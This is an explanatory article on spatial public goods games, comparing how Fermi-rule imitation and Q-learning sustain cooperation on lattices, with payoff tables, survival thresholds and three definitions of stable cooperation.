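# Q-learning and Fermi imitation in spatial public goods games: which rule sustains cooperation

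## The game, the two rules and three meanings of stable cooperation

The public goods game models cooperation in groups. Each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a fixed factor and split equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. In the spatial version, players sit on a grid and share pools with their neighbours. Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread or die out depending on the payoffs they bring. Researchers in this field use the spatial game to find out when cooperation can last even though each player would do better by letting the others contribute.

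The outcome depends on how players revise their choices. In most of the literature, a player compares its earnings with a neighbour's and may copy that neighbour's choice, with a probability set by the Fermi rule. A newer line of work uses reinforcement learning, usually Q-learning, in which a player tries actions and keeps track of what they earned. Published comparisons disagree about which rule sustains more cooperation. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, found that Q-learners start to cooperate at a lower return on contributions than copiers do. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025) reports a run in which copiers maintained a high level of cooperation, while Q-learners ended up in a mixed state with less cooperation. The results differ partly because the studies set up the game differently and partly because they use different meanings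 of "stable".

### Payoffs in a group of five

A cooperator contributes one unit to the pool. A defector, or free-rider, contributes nothing. The game multiplies the total by a number r, the synergy factor, and splits the result equally among all five members. Write N_C for the number of cooperators in the group, counting the player itself if it contributes. The payoffs, in the standard form that Perc (2017), in *High-performance parallel computing in the classroom using the public goods game*, sets out, are then:

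- cooperator: r × N_C / 5 − 1
- defector: r × N_C / 5

Suppose m of the other four players cooperate. A player earns r × m / 5 by withholding and r × (m + 1) / 5 − 1 by contributing. Contributing therefore lowers the player's payoff by 1 − r/5, whatever the others do. This loss is positive whenever r is below 5. At r = 4, for example, one contributed unit becomes four, of which 0.8 returns to the player and 3.2 goes to the other members, leaving the player 0.2 worse off.

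| Other cooperators in the group (r = 4) | Payoff if the player contributes | Payoff if it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Withholding earns a player more than contributing in every row, yet each player earns 3 if everyone contributes and nothing if nobody does. The same conflict exists for every r between 1 and 5.

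The payoff gap between a defector and a cooperator in the same group is easy to confuse with what a player gains by withholding. The defector earns exactly 1 more than the cooperator at any r, because both receive the same share and only the cooperator contributed. At r = 4, a cooperator would earn only 0.2 more by withholding. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) analyses a model in which the whole population plays in a single group and players copy one another according to payoff differences. The shared return cancels out of every such difference, so r has no effect on Fermi copiers. With mutation that favours neither action, cooperators make up at most half of the population on average, even when r is so high that every player would earn more by contributing. The proof requires every defector to earn more than every cooperator, which does not hold on a grid, where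 neighbours draw on different pools. But it does show that copying a player who earns more can lower one's own payoff.

### One-group and five-group payoffs on the lattice

The usual grid is a square lattice whose edges wrap around, so every player has four nearest neighbours. Each player and its four neighbours form a group centred on that player, so there are as many groups as players. Each player belongs to five groups, its own and the four centred on its neighbours.

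Authors differ over which of these groups count towards a player's payoff. Under five-group accounting, the payoff is the sum over all five. Perc uses this version, as do Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*. Under one-group accounting, only the group centred on the player counts. Zheng and colleagues use this version for their Q-learners, reasoning that a learner's estimate should reflect the game it started itself. One-group payoffs can also be combined with Fermi copying, as Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026) do in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, on a random network in which each player has a fixed number of neighbours.

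Contributing breaks even at r = 5 under both one-group and five-group accounting. With five groups, a cooperator contributes five units instead of one, and its total loss from contributing is 5 − r instead of 1 − r/5. At r = 4, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 3 under one-group accounting and 15 under five-group accounting. The five-group payoff also depends on the actions of thirteen players rather than five, because the neighbours' groups include the neighbours' neighbours. Szolnoki and colleagues point out that shared group membership links players who are not adjacent on the lattice, and that these links alter how noise affects cooperation.

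### The Fermi rule

Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, introduced the rule for a two-player game, and later authors carried it over to public goods. An update goes as follows. Pick a player x at random, and pick one of its four neighbours, y, at random. Work out both payoffs, P_x and P_y. Player x then takes over y's action with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(P_x − P_y) / K]).

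K is the noise level. As K approaches zero, x copies y only if y earned more. As K grows very large, the probability that x copies y approaches one half, whatever their payoffs. In between, x usually copies a neighbour who does better and occasionally copies one who does worse, which Perc interprets as the result of errors of judgement, poor information or outside influences. Some papers, including Foster and colleagues', write β for 1/K, so a large β means little noise.

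With r = 4 and one-group payoffs again, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 1.4, and a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 1.6. If the cooperator picks the defector, the exponent at K = 0.5 is (1.4 − 1.6) / 0.5 = −0.4, and the copying probability is 1 / (1 + 0.67), or about 0.60. At K = 0.1 the exponent is −2 and the probability is about 0.88. If the defector picks the cooperator instead, it copies with probability 0.40 at K = 0.5 and 0.12 at K = 0.1. The same payoff gap of 0.2 therefore affects copying much more strongly at the lower K.

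If both payoffs are multiplied by five, the gap becomes 1.0, and K = 0.5 again gives an imitation probability of 0.88. So K = 0.5 applied to five-group totals is the same rule as K = 0.1 applied to the average payoff per group, and a value of K is hard to interpret without knowing how the payoffs were calculated. Szolnoki and colleagues divide K by the group size for a related reason, to keep results for groups of different sizes comparable.

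Payoffs also depend on a player's position on the lattice. At r = 4, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 2.2. If its fourth neighbour is a defector with no other cooperating neighbour, that defector earns 0.8. The defector is then more likely to copy the cooperator than the reverse, which is how clusters of cooperators can survive.

The procedure above changes one player at a time. On a lattice of L × L players, L² such updates make one Monte Carlo step, so each player gets one chance to change on average. In synchronous updating, all players revise their strategies at once, based on the same state of the lattice. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, define a time step as one update per player in both schemes, exactly one in the synchronous case and one on average in the other. This makes time steps comparable, but Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary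 games on graphs*, warn that the two schemes produce fundamentally different patterns in spatial models. The effect seems to be moderate for Fermi copiers in the public goods game. Zheng and colleagues found that synchronous copiers need a somewhat higher r before cooperation appears.

### Q-learning

A Q-learner keeps a table of reward estimates, called a Q-table, instead of copying other players. The table has one row for each state, meaning a situation the player can tell apart, and one column for each action. Each entry is a running estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action in that state. In the simplest design, the state is self-regarding and records only the player's last action, so the table has two rows and two columns. In a neighbour-aware design, the state records something about what the neighbours did. Zheng and colleagues use three states, depending on whether the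 four neighbours include more cooperators than defectors, equally many, or fewer. *Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses ten, which combine the player's last action with the exact number of other contributors.

After each round the player revises the one entry it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next state).

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future reward counts. "Best value in the next state" is the larger of the two entries in the row for the player's new state, and it serves as an estimate of all later reward.

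Suppose the cooperator from the earlier example, with its payoff of 1.4, has a table value of 0.5 for contributing in its current state, and the best entry in its next state is 2.0. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the default values in Zheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues, the new value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (1.4 + 0.9 × 2.0) = 0.45 + 0.32 = 0.77. The update moves the estimate a tenth of the way from 0.5 to the target in brackets, 3.2. More than half of that target comes from the future term, so a contribution that loses 0.2 now can still end up with the higher value if it tends to lead to a better state.

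These estimates change slowly. If the player earned 1.4 in every round and always returned to the same state, and contributing was the best action there, the estimated value of contributing would settle at 1.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 14. Each update would close 1 per cent of the remaining distance, since α × (1 − γ) = 0.01. Going from near zero to within 1 per cent of the final value would take roughly 460 updates of that entry, even if the neighbours never changed. In the actual game the neighbours are also learning, so the value that the estimate approaches keeps changing.

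Under epsilon-greedy choice, a player picks an action at random with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the action with the higher value in the current row of its table. Without exploration, it might never learn what the other action is now worth. Zheng and colleagues set ε to 0.01 and update synchronously, so all players act, then all collect their rewards, and then all revise their tables. Li and colleagues let a player choose separately in each of its five groups, so it can contribute in one and withhold in another, but it learns only from the group centred on itself.

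### What separates the rules

| | Fermi rule | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the player must observe | Its own payoff, plus one neighbour's action and payoff | Its own payoff and its state, which may include neighbours' actions but not their payoffs |
| What an update changes | The player's action, which becomes the neighbour's | One entry in the player's own Q-table |
| An action that nobody plays any more | Cannot return without mutation | Can return through exploration |
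| Response to the situation | None: the same action until the next successful copy | A separate preferred action for each state |
| Weight on future rewards | None | Set by γ |

Foster and colleagues call rules of the first kind extrinsic, because players look at what others earn, and call rules intrinsic when players look at their own actual or possible payoffs. Q-learning is not among the four rules they analyse, but it fits the intrinsic description. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, object that copying requires players to reveal their payoffs, and that people often see what others do without seeing what they earn. A Q-learner does not need to know others' payoffs or even r, but it has to go through the long trial-and-error phase.

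Under the Fermi rule, players copy their neighbours' actions, and the population's only memory is the current arrangement of cooperators and defectors. Q-learners copy nothing from each other. They affect each other only through the rewards and states that their actions create, so two neighbours can both contribute in the same round while holding quite different Q-tables. "Cooperator" therefore means something different under each rule. A Fermi cooperator contributes in every round until it copies a defector, whereas a Q-learner counts as a cooperator only in the rounds when it contributes. A Q-learner may contribute when few of its neighbours do and withhold when many do, but how much it can adapt to its neighbours in this way depends on how its states are defined.

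Szabó and Fáth call imitation non-innovative because it cannot introduce an action that nobody currently plays. Once cooperators or defectors go extinct on the lattice, everyone plays the other action permanently. All-cooperator and all-defector populations are therefore absorbing states, which the process can enter but never leave. A small rate of mutation, in which players occasionally switch actions at random, makes them non-absorbing. They are also non-absorbing for Q-learners as long as ε is above zero.

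### Three meanings of "stable"

#### Cooperators survive

Cooperation is stable in the weakest sense if some cooperators persist in the long run. The lowest r at which this happens is the survival threshold, r_c.

Under Fermi imitation without mutation, a strategy that dies out cannot return. Szabó and Fáth note that chance eventually makes any finite population of imitators uniform, although the waiting time grows very rapidly with population size. In practice, cooperation therefore counts as surviving if it lasts through a long run on a large lattice. Perc used lattices of 2048 × 2048 players and up to three million Monte Carlo steps close to the threshold, and found that a 128 × 128 lattice distorts the transition.

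With Q-learners the difficulty is the opposite, because contributions never disappear, even if every player has learned to defect. In the choice rule given by Li and colleagues, a player picks between the two actions at random with probability ε, and so takes the less-valued action with probability ε/2. If every player's table ranks defection first in every state, a share of about ε/2 still contributes in each round. At ε = 0.01 that is 0.5 per cent, or about 50 players on a lattice of 100 × 100.

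Cooperation therefore counts as surviving among Q-learners only if the share of players contributing is above this exploration floor. If a share g of the players currently prefer to contribute, the share that actually contributes is g × (1 − ε/2) + (1 − g) × ε/2, which simplifies to ε/2 + g × (1 − ε). A measured share of 5 per cent then implies that about 4.5 per cent prefer to contribute if ε = 0.01, but that nobody does if ε = 0.1. Fermi models with mutation also have a floor, but it is not simply half the mutation rate, because a mutant cooperator keeps contributing until it copies a defector, and others may copy it in the meantime. The Fermi benchmark of Li and colleagues includes mutation with a probability of 0.01.

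#### The share settles

Cooperation can also be stable in that the share of cooperators stops drifting, so the result no longer depends on when the run ends. Perc gives a good criterion for this, which is that the population has reached its stationary state once the average share no longer depends on the length of the measurement period. Data from before that point have to be discarded. Individual players usually keep changing strategy in the stationary state. Clusters form and dissolve, and Q-learners switch back and forth, while the overall share stays steady.

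A settled share can be zero, so this meaning does not imply the first. A high share halfway through a run also does not imply a high share at the end. *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026) describes a Fermi run in which cooperation climbs to nearly 0.8 by step 400, then drops and fluctuates around 0.68. Stopping the run at step 400 would have overstated cooperation by more than 10 percentage points.

With Q-learners, early results can be misleading for longer. Zheng and colleagues fill the Q-tables with random values at the start, so about half of the players contribute at first by chance, and the share stays near that level for a while before it declines. Li and colleagues found that at low r, cooperation falls slowly, collapses after about 10,000 steps and ends near zero. At intermediate r it also collapses, but then recovers and levels off. The two cases look much alike up to the collapse, so someone who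 stopped the run at the low point would class the second as a failure. Li and colleagues discard the first 10 billion steps before averaging.

The level of cooperation can be independent of when a run stops and still depend on how it started. In Szabó and Tőke's two-player game, the steady density of cooperators depended on neither the stopping time nor the initial arrangement. Foster and colleagues add mutation, which gives a single steady state from any start. Without mutation, a small Fermi population can settle at full cooperation in one run and full defection in the next.

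#### Nobody gains by deviating, and defectors do not take over

The strongest sense concerns incentives and has two conditions. The first is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, that no player can earn more by changing only its own behaviour. The second is resistance to invasion, and its classic version is the evolutionarily stable strategy. Szabó and Fáth define this as a strategy that, once the whole population uses it, earns strictly more than any small minority of mutants playing something else, so the mutants die out.

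In a single round with r below 5, full cooperation fails the first half of this definition, since a player who withholds their contribution gains 1 − r/5. Full defection passes, because a lone contributor loses that same amount. Cooperators can still survive on a lattice at these values of r, and their share of the population can level off. A run with a steady mix of cooperators and defectors is evidence for stability in the first two senses, but does not establish it in the third.

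When players copy, one of the two halves can hold without the other. Take r = 6 and one-group payoffs, and start from full cooperation, where everyone earns 5. A player who withholds now earns 4.8, so deviating lowers its own payoff, but it also lowers each neighbour's payoff to 3.8. A neighbour who compares the two payoffs sees that the defector earns more and copies it. The two adjacent defectors then earn 3.6 each, less than the 3.8 of the cooperators beside them, and one of them switches back. Takiguchi and Nemoto work through this case for copying without noise. Small clusters of defectors alternate between one member and two and wander across the network, merging when they meet, so defectors become rarer only in inverse proportion to time. Full cooperation is an equilibrium, and defectors do not take over, but copying does not quite get rid of them.

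Szabó and Tőke call full cooperation stable when any arrangement of defectors eventually loses. Their definition does not require that a player gain nothing by deviating, and they found a range of payoffs in which full cooperation is stable although a lone defector earns more than every cooperator around it. For Q-learners, checking whether a player gains by deviating is harder than checking whether defectors eventually lose. If the neighbours' states record what a player does, withholding a contribution in one round can change how those neighbours act later, so the one-round gain of 1 − r/5 no longer determines whether the player benefits from deviating. That requires comparing the full streams of reward from cooperating and deviating, with the neighbours' learned policies held fixed.

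## Copying neighbours: how clusters keep cooperators alive under the Fermi rule

Cooperators on a lattice can survive at values of r where each would earn more by free-riding. Copying passes an action from neighbour to neighbour, so cooperators end up in clusters, where they mostly share pools with one another. Researchers call this effect network reciprocity. To test how much depends on fixed neighbours, Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, drew each group's members afresh from the whole population at every step. Cooperators then survived only above r = 5, where a player's own contribution returns more than the player put in, and they never coexisted with defectors. With fixed neighbours on a square lattice, and at the noise levels most papers use, the survival threshold falls to between 3.7 and 4.6, with most of the spread due to how authors count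 payoffs.

### From pairs to groups of five

Szabó and Tőke devised the Fermi rule for a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each side does better by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player on their lattice played against its neighbours and itself. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector facing a cooperator earned b (a number above 1), and all other payoffs were 0. In Nowak and May's earlier lattice model, players copied the highest earner in their neighbourhood. Szabó and Tőke instead had each player consider one random neighbour, which demanded less of the players and made approximate calculations easier.

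At K = 0.5, cooperators and defectors coexisted for b between about 1.27 and 1.66. Defectors died out below this range and cooperators died out above it. Near the upper end, the remaining cooperators formed scattered colonies that drifted, merged, split and sometimes vanished. Near the lower end, the defectors were scattered. A lone defector among cooperators earned more than anyone else on the lattice, but eventually a neighbour copied it, which reduced the first defector's earnings. Small groups of defectors therefore moved around the lattice without growing much.

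In 2002, Szabó and Hauert's *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games* applied the rule to groups of five. They focused on a version in which players may opt out, but also simulated the ordinary game. For simplicity and speed, they counted each player's payoff from only one group. They also added a small cost for switching strategies. At K = 0.1, cooperators died out below r = 4.526. Just above that threshold, the surviving cooperators again formed drifting colonies.

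The share of cooperators falls continuously to zero at this threshold, roughly as the square root of the distance to it (the fitted exponent is 0.55). Physicists know this behaviour from directed percolation, a standard model of an activity that spreads from site to site and can die out for good. Cooperators are therefore sparse just above the threshold, and a small lattice can lose the last of them by chance. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, advise using lattices of 200 to 1,600 players a side, depending on how close the run is to an extinction point, and discarding the first 10,000 to one million steps before measuring.

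### Who earns more at the edge of a cluster

Most changes on the lattice happen where cooperators and defectors meet, and the payoffs there can be worked out by hand. Under five-group accounting, a player shares two of its five pools with each nearest or diagonal neighbour, and one with each player two steps away in a straight line. Flores and colleagues therefore give the player itself a weight of 5, each of its four nearest and four diagonal neighbours a weight of 2, and each of the four players two steps away a weight of 1. W is the sum of the weights of all the cooperators among these thirteen players. The player earns r × W / 5, minus 5 if it contributes.

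Suppose a straight border separates a region of only cooperators from a region of only defectors. For a cooperator at the border, W is the sum of contributions from itself (5), three nearest neighbours (6), two diagonal neighbours (4) and three players two steps away (3). Its W is therefore 18, and it earns 18r/5 − 5. The defector facing it has W = 7 and earns 7r/5. The cooperator earns more when 11r/5 > 5, or r > 25/11 (about 2.27).

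A single defector surrounded by cooperators has W = 20 and earns 4r. Each cooperator next to it shares two of its five groups with the defector, so it has W = 23 and earns 23r/5 − 5. The defector earns more than these neighbours until 3r/5 reaches 5, at r = 25/3, or about 8.3. For r between 2.27 and 8.3, cooperators therefore earn more than defectors along a flat front, but a lone defector inside a cluster still earns more than the cooperators next to it.

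Other arrangements fall in between. The table compares a cooperator with an adjacent defector in five of them.

| Arrangement | Cooperator's payoff, five groups | Defector's payoff, five groups | Cooperator leads above r = (five groups) | Cooperator leads above r = (one group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing each other across a straight border | 18r/5 − 5 | 7r/5 | 2.27 | 1.67 |
| At the edge of a 2 × 2 block of defectors | 20r/5 − 5 | 14r/5 | 4.17 | 2.5 |
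| Outer corner of a step in the border, and the defector in the angle of the step | 15r/5 − 5 | 10r/5 | 5 | 5 |
| One cooperator jutting out from a straight border, and the defector beside it | 12r/5 − 5 | 9r/5 | 8.33 | never |
| Lone defector and its neighbour | 23r/5 − 5 | 20r/5 | 8.33 | never |

At r = 4.5 and K = 0.5, cooperators and defectors coexist in a shifting mixture because defectors earn less when they are next to each other. On a straight border, a cooperator earns 11.2 and a defector earns 6.3, so a defector that compares itself with a cooperator across the border is almost certain to switch. A lone defector among cooperators earns 18 while its neighbours earn 15.7, and a neighbour that compares itself with the defector copies it with probability 0.99. Once the defectors have spread into a 2 × 2 block, each earns 12.6 and the cooperators around them earn 13, so a defector that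 compares itself with one of these cooperators switches with probability 0.69. Defectors therefore keep invading the clusters, but their payoffs fall as they spread, and cooperators move back in.

The same table shows why cooperators need r far above 2.27 to survive. When a defector on a straight border switches, the new cooperator juts out into defector territory and earns less than the defectors on either side of it until r = 8.33. If a few neighbours in a row have switched, the row ends in a step, and the cooperator at the step's outer corner earns less than the defector at its inner corner until r = 5. Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, used this step to estimate a survival threshold of 5, but their simulations gave 3.748. They acknowledge that other moves also shift the boundary and that including them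 all would make the calculation unmanageable.

We can therefore use local payoff comparisons to identify likely moves, but the threshold depends on how often each arrangement occurs. Approximations that track only small neighbourhoods are inaccurate for the same reason. Szabó and Hauert used one that tracks pairs of adjacent players and got a threshold of 2.694, compared with 4.526 in the simulations.

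Under one-group accounting, a lone defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 4r/5. Each neighbour's group also has four cooperators, including the neighbour itself, so the neighbour earns 4r/5 − 1 after contributing 1. The defector therefore earns exactly 1 more than each neighbour at every r.

The two versions differ in how a contribution's benefit is split between the contributor and its neighbours. With one-group payoffs, contributing adds r/5 to the contributor's own payoff and r/5 to each neighbour's, including that of any defector the contributor might copy. The contributor therefore gains no advantage over that defector to offset the cost. With five-group payoffs, contributing returns r to the contributor and only 2r/5 to each neighbour. The difference of 3r/5 exceeds the cost of 5 once r passes 8.33.

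### Three phases and two thresholds

Szolnoki and colleagues mapped the outcomes for five-group payoffs, using lattices of 400 to 1,600 players a side and runs of up to 100,000 steps. Each run started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors placed at random. Only defectors remained at low r, and only cooperators remained at high r. The two coexisted at intermediate values.

At K = 0.5, the usual figures for the two boundaries are 3.74, above which cooperators survive, and 5.49, above which they drive out defectors. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) and *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2010) both give these values. *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game* (Javarone and Battiston, 2016) gives 3.75 and 5.5, and its simulations with 10,000 players agree. Szolnoki and Perc put the extinction point at 3.748, so 3.74 looks like the same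 result truncated to two decimals. The values are well supported, but they apply only to one lattice, one noise level and five-group payoffs. A Fermi run used as a baseline for another method should be compared with the thresholds for its own settings.

Cooperators and defectors continue to coexist as r passes through 5, where the individual incentive changes sign. Both survive at r = 4.5, although each cooperator would earn 0.5 more by defecting, and at r = 5.2, although each defector would earn 0.2 more by contributing. A copier sees only what a neighbour earns at a different position on the lattice, and never works out what it would earn itself by switching actions.

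### Less noise helps groups of five

In pairwise games on a square lattice, cooperators do best with moderate noise (K). Szolnoki and colleagues confirmed this for public goods games played in pairs. The survival threshold was lowest at an intermediate K and rose to r = 2 both as K approached zero and as it became very large. At r = 2, a player in a group of two gets back all of their own contribution. With groups of five, the threshold instead fell steadily as K approached zero, so cooperators did best when players hardly ever copied someone who earned less.

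Szolnoki and colleagues base their explanation on triangles, which are sets of three players who are all neighbours of one another. Earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma had found that cooperators need some noise on lattices without triangles, and do best without noise where triangles overlap throughout the lattice. A square lattice has no triangles, so the four outer players in a group of five are not neighbours, but the pool they share connects them much as triangles would.

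Szolnoki and colleagues tested this idea on other networks. On the honeycomb lattice, which has no triangles, going from pairs to groups of four also removed the dip. Larger groups had the same effect on a random network with few triangles. On the triangular lattice, which already has overlapping triangles, the threshold fell steadily as noise approached zero, both for pairs and for groups of seven. The results on all four networks fit the explanation, but none of these experiments separates the effect of the indirect links from the other effects of a larger group.

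Results with one-group payoffs suggest that group size alone is not enough. Flores and colleagues ran the one-group game on a square lattice at K = 0.001 and found that cooperators died out whenever r was below 5. At K = 0.1 they survive down to about r = 4.6, so a little noise helps here, as it does in pairwise games. The similarity makes sense because the one-group game can be rewritten as a set of prisoner's dilemmas that each player plays against its neighbours and itself, as Flores and colleagues show. A player's one-group payoff depends only on itself and its nearest neighbours, so it lacks the indirect links that Szolnoki and colleagues describe.

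Flores and colleagues also tried the kagome lattice, where each player again has four neighbours but adjacent players share a neighbour. Cooperators survived there below r = 5 even at K = 0.001, because those inside a cluster could support those at its edge. On a random network with four neighbours per player, Takiguchi and Nemoto found that some cooperators survive among one-group copiers down to r = 2.5 without noise.

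Perc and colleagues' conclusion that noise plays "at most a side role" in group games is a fair summary only for low K. When Javarone and Battiston raised K step by step with five-group payoffs, the two thresholds moved closer together until they met at r = 5, at a K of about 10. Above that K, there was no lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors, and clustering no longer gave cooperators an advantage.

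Takiguchi and Nemoto derived the meeting point mathematically. When K is large, players copy almost at random, and payoffs change the odds only slightly. Averaged over the clusters that random copying produces, cooperators' gains from cooperating neighbours exactly cancel their losses to nearby defectors, leaving only r − 5, the player's own return on contributing. The result holds for both ways of counting payoffs. However, it describes an infinite random network, and chance matters more on a finite lattice. In Javarone and Battiston's simulations with K well above 10 and r near 5, some runs ended in full cooperation and others in full defection.

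### What payoff accounting does to the threshold

In *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc (2011) directly compared payoffs summed over five groups with payoffs from one group. They set K at 0.5 for five groups and 0.1 for one, so the noise per group was the same and cannot explain the result. With one-group payoffs, the survival threshold for small groups was r/G = 0.915, where G is the group size, or an r of about 4.58 for groups of five. With five-group payoffs, a run at r = 3.7 ended with only defectors, which fits the threshold of 3.748.

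Counting all five groups therefore lowers the threshold by about 0.8. If two studies used the same lattice, copying rule and effective noise at r = 4.2, cooperation would survive in the one that counted five groups and die out in the one that counted a single group. Other one-group results agree with the higher figure. Szabó and Hauert report 4.526, which includes their switching cost, and Zheng and colleagues report 4.59 for the Fermi copiers they compare with their Q-learners.

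Szolnoki and Perc attribute the difference to where players' income comes from. Cooperators do better when players get part of their payoff from others they cannot copy. Under five-group accounting, eight of the twelve other players who affect a player's income are not its neighbours, so it cannot copy them. The weights are also consistent with this explanation, because a defector on the edge of a cluster gets relatively less from the cooperator it is competing with and more from players further away.

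Szolnoki and Perc also simulated groups of up to 445 players. When players copied only nearest neighbours, the threshold relative to group size kept falling as groups grew and showed no sign of returning to 1, its value in well-mixed populations. Larger groups bring the game closer to one in which everyone plays with everyone, but in these simulations the difference between whom a player earns from and whom it copies seems to matter more.

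### How stable is it?

By the weakest standard, survival, cooperation under the Fermi rule is stable over a wide range in which players gain by free-riding, from r = 3.75 to 5 with five-group payoffs and from about 4.6 to 5 with one-group payoffs. Nearly all of these results come from runs that started with half the players cooperating, and the starting state affects survival. Flores and colleagues placed a single cluster of cooperators among defectors at r = 4 and K = 0.001, with five-group payoffs. Clusters of three or fewer always died out. Larger ones often took hold, particularly once they filled a 3 × 3 block. Small clusters fail because the defectors next to them earn more. Even in a 2 × 2 block, each cooperator earns 3.8, while the defectors next to it earn 4.

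A random start with 10 per cent cooperators also failed at r = 4, possibly in part because the lattice had only 10,000 sites. At that density, a lattice of this size contains about one 2 × 2 block of cooperators on average, while a much larger one would by chance contain some bigger clusters.

When cooperators took hold, their share of the population settled at about 0.54, whether the run began with one cluster of cooperators or with cooperators and defectors scattered in equal numbers. The Fermi rule therefore sustains cooperation well when judged by the settled share. Javarone and Battiston call the mixture metastable because chance would eventually leave any finite population with only cooperators or only defectors, but their populations were still mixed after a million updates per player.

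Copying does worst when judged by players' incentives. When r is above or below 5, mixtures of cooperators and defectors fail this standard because either the cooperators or the defectors would earn more by switching. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) gives a formula for what the rule selects for instead when payoffs have only a slight influence on copying. In this limit, an action spreads at a rate proportional to the difference between what its users earn and what their neighbours earn. The formula does not include a player's own gain from switching.

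Above r = 5.49, at K = 0.5, full cooperation meets both conditions of the strongest standard, at least in one sense. A player that withholds its contributions loses r − 5, and defectors eventually disappear. This takes time when r is below 8.33, because a lone defector then earns more than its neighbours, and they copy it at first. Without noise (K = 0), some defectors may never disappear. Takiguchi and Nemoto showed that the wandering defectors of their one-group case also appear on a random network with five-group payoffs and K = 0, for r between 6.25 and 8.33, and that the last group of them never disappears. Szolnoki and colleagues had classed this region as full cooperation on the square lattice. The disagreement concerns a vanishing share of defectors, so it barely affects the level of cooperation, but it matters to a claim that defectors cannot persist.

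At r = 6, each player would earn more by contributing, whatever the others did. But once everyone defects, players who only imitate their neighbours keep defecting because they have no cooperator to copy. Occasional mutation helps only a little. A single mutant cooperator earns 1 instead of the 0 it would earn by defecting, but each defector beside it earns 2.4. With K = 0.5, the mutant goes back to defecting with probability 0.94 when it next compares itself with one of them. Cooperation can restart only if several mutants appear close together, or if one keeps cooperating long enough for its neighbours to copy it.

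## Q-learning against the Fermi rule on the same lattice

When players copy their neighbours and count only the payoff from the group centred on themselves, cooperators on a square lattice die out once r falls below about 4.6. Zheng and colleagues kept the game and the lattice but replaced copying with Q-learning, and cooperation survived down to an r of about 3.29. This is the most direct comparison of the two rules, and its result is clear when payoffs come from one group. The reason the learners contribute is less certain, and the ranking could reverse if payoffs came from all five groups a player belongs to.

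### The comparison

Zheng and colleagues used a lattice of 100 × 100 players. The Q-learners had three states (more cooperators than defectors among the four neighbours, equally many, or fewer), with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. The Fermi imitators had a noise level K of 0.1. Zheng and colleagues refer readers to Szabó and Hauert and to Flores and colleagues for the remaining details of the Fermi runs.

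| Rule | Updating | Survival threshold r_c | Loss from one contribution at r_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | One player at a time | 4.59 | 0.08 |
| Fermi | All players at once | 4.80 | 0.04 |
| Q-learning | All players at once | 3.29 | 0.34 |

The main comparison is between the Fermi threshold of r = 4.59 and the Q-learning threshold of r = 3.29. However, the learners all act and update together, so the synchronous Fermi run is the closer match. Zheng and colleagues report that this run raises the Fermi threshold to 4.80, which widens the gap from 1.3 to 1.5, but they don't show its data. The incentives at these thresholds differ by a larger factor. Learners at their threshold give up 0.34 units with every contribution, about four times what copiers give up at r = 4.59 and more than eight times what they give up at r = 4.80.

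The learners' threshold is the point where the share of contributors rises above the exploration floor of about 0.5 per cent. This point is harder to locate than an extinction, but an error of a few hundredths would hardly matter next to a gap of more than 1.

### Why a learner might contribute

To explain the result, Zheng and colleagues looked closely at runs with r = 3.32, just above the learners' threshold. The payoffs at this r are:

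| Contributing neighbours | What the learner sees | Payoff if it contributes | Payoff if it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | More defectors | −0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | More defectors | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 2 | Equally many | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| 3 | More cooperators | 1.66 | 1.99 |
| 4 | More cooperators | 2.32 | 2.66 |

At the start, the three states are about equally common. Defectors earn more than cooperators, so the learners come to rank defection higher. The share of cooperators falls, and most players end up with more defectors than cooperators as neighbors.

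According to Zheng and colleagues, most of the remaining cooperation arises among these players, who cannot tell whether they have one contributing neighbour or none. If they have none, contributing loses 0.34 and withholding earns nothing. If they have one, contributing earns 0.33 and withholding earns 0.66. The researchers argue that withholding tends to push the neighbourhood back to having no contributors, where there is nothing to earn, while contributing keeps open the chance of reaching an even split, where both actions earn more. A player who gives enough weight to future rewards will therefore sometimes accept the smaller payoff now.

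Under the update formula, contributing matches withholding if the next state is worth 0.34 / 0.9, or about 0.38, more on average after contributing than after withholding. One extra contributing neighbour adds 0.66 to a player's reward in a single round. Contributing therefore keeps up with withholding if it brings one extra contributor for one round a little more than half the time, or a smaller improvement that lasts longer.

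### Cooperation without clusters

The two rules distribute cooperators differently on the lattice. Under the Fermi rule at r = 4.60, just above that rule's threshold, about 13 per cent of players cooperate, and they form clusters that keep changing shape. Under Q-learning at r = 3.32, cooperators are spread across the whole lattice, and Zheng and colleagues saw no apparent clusters.

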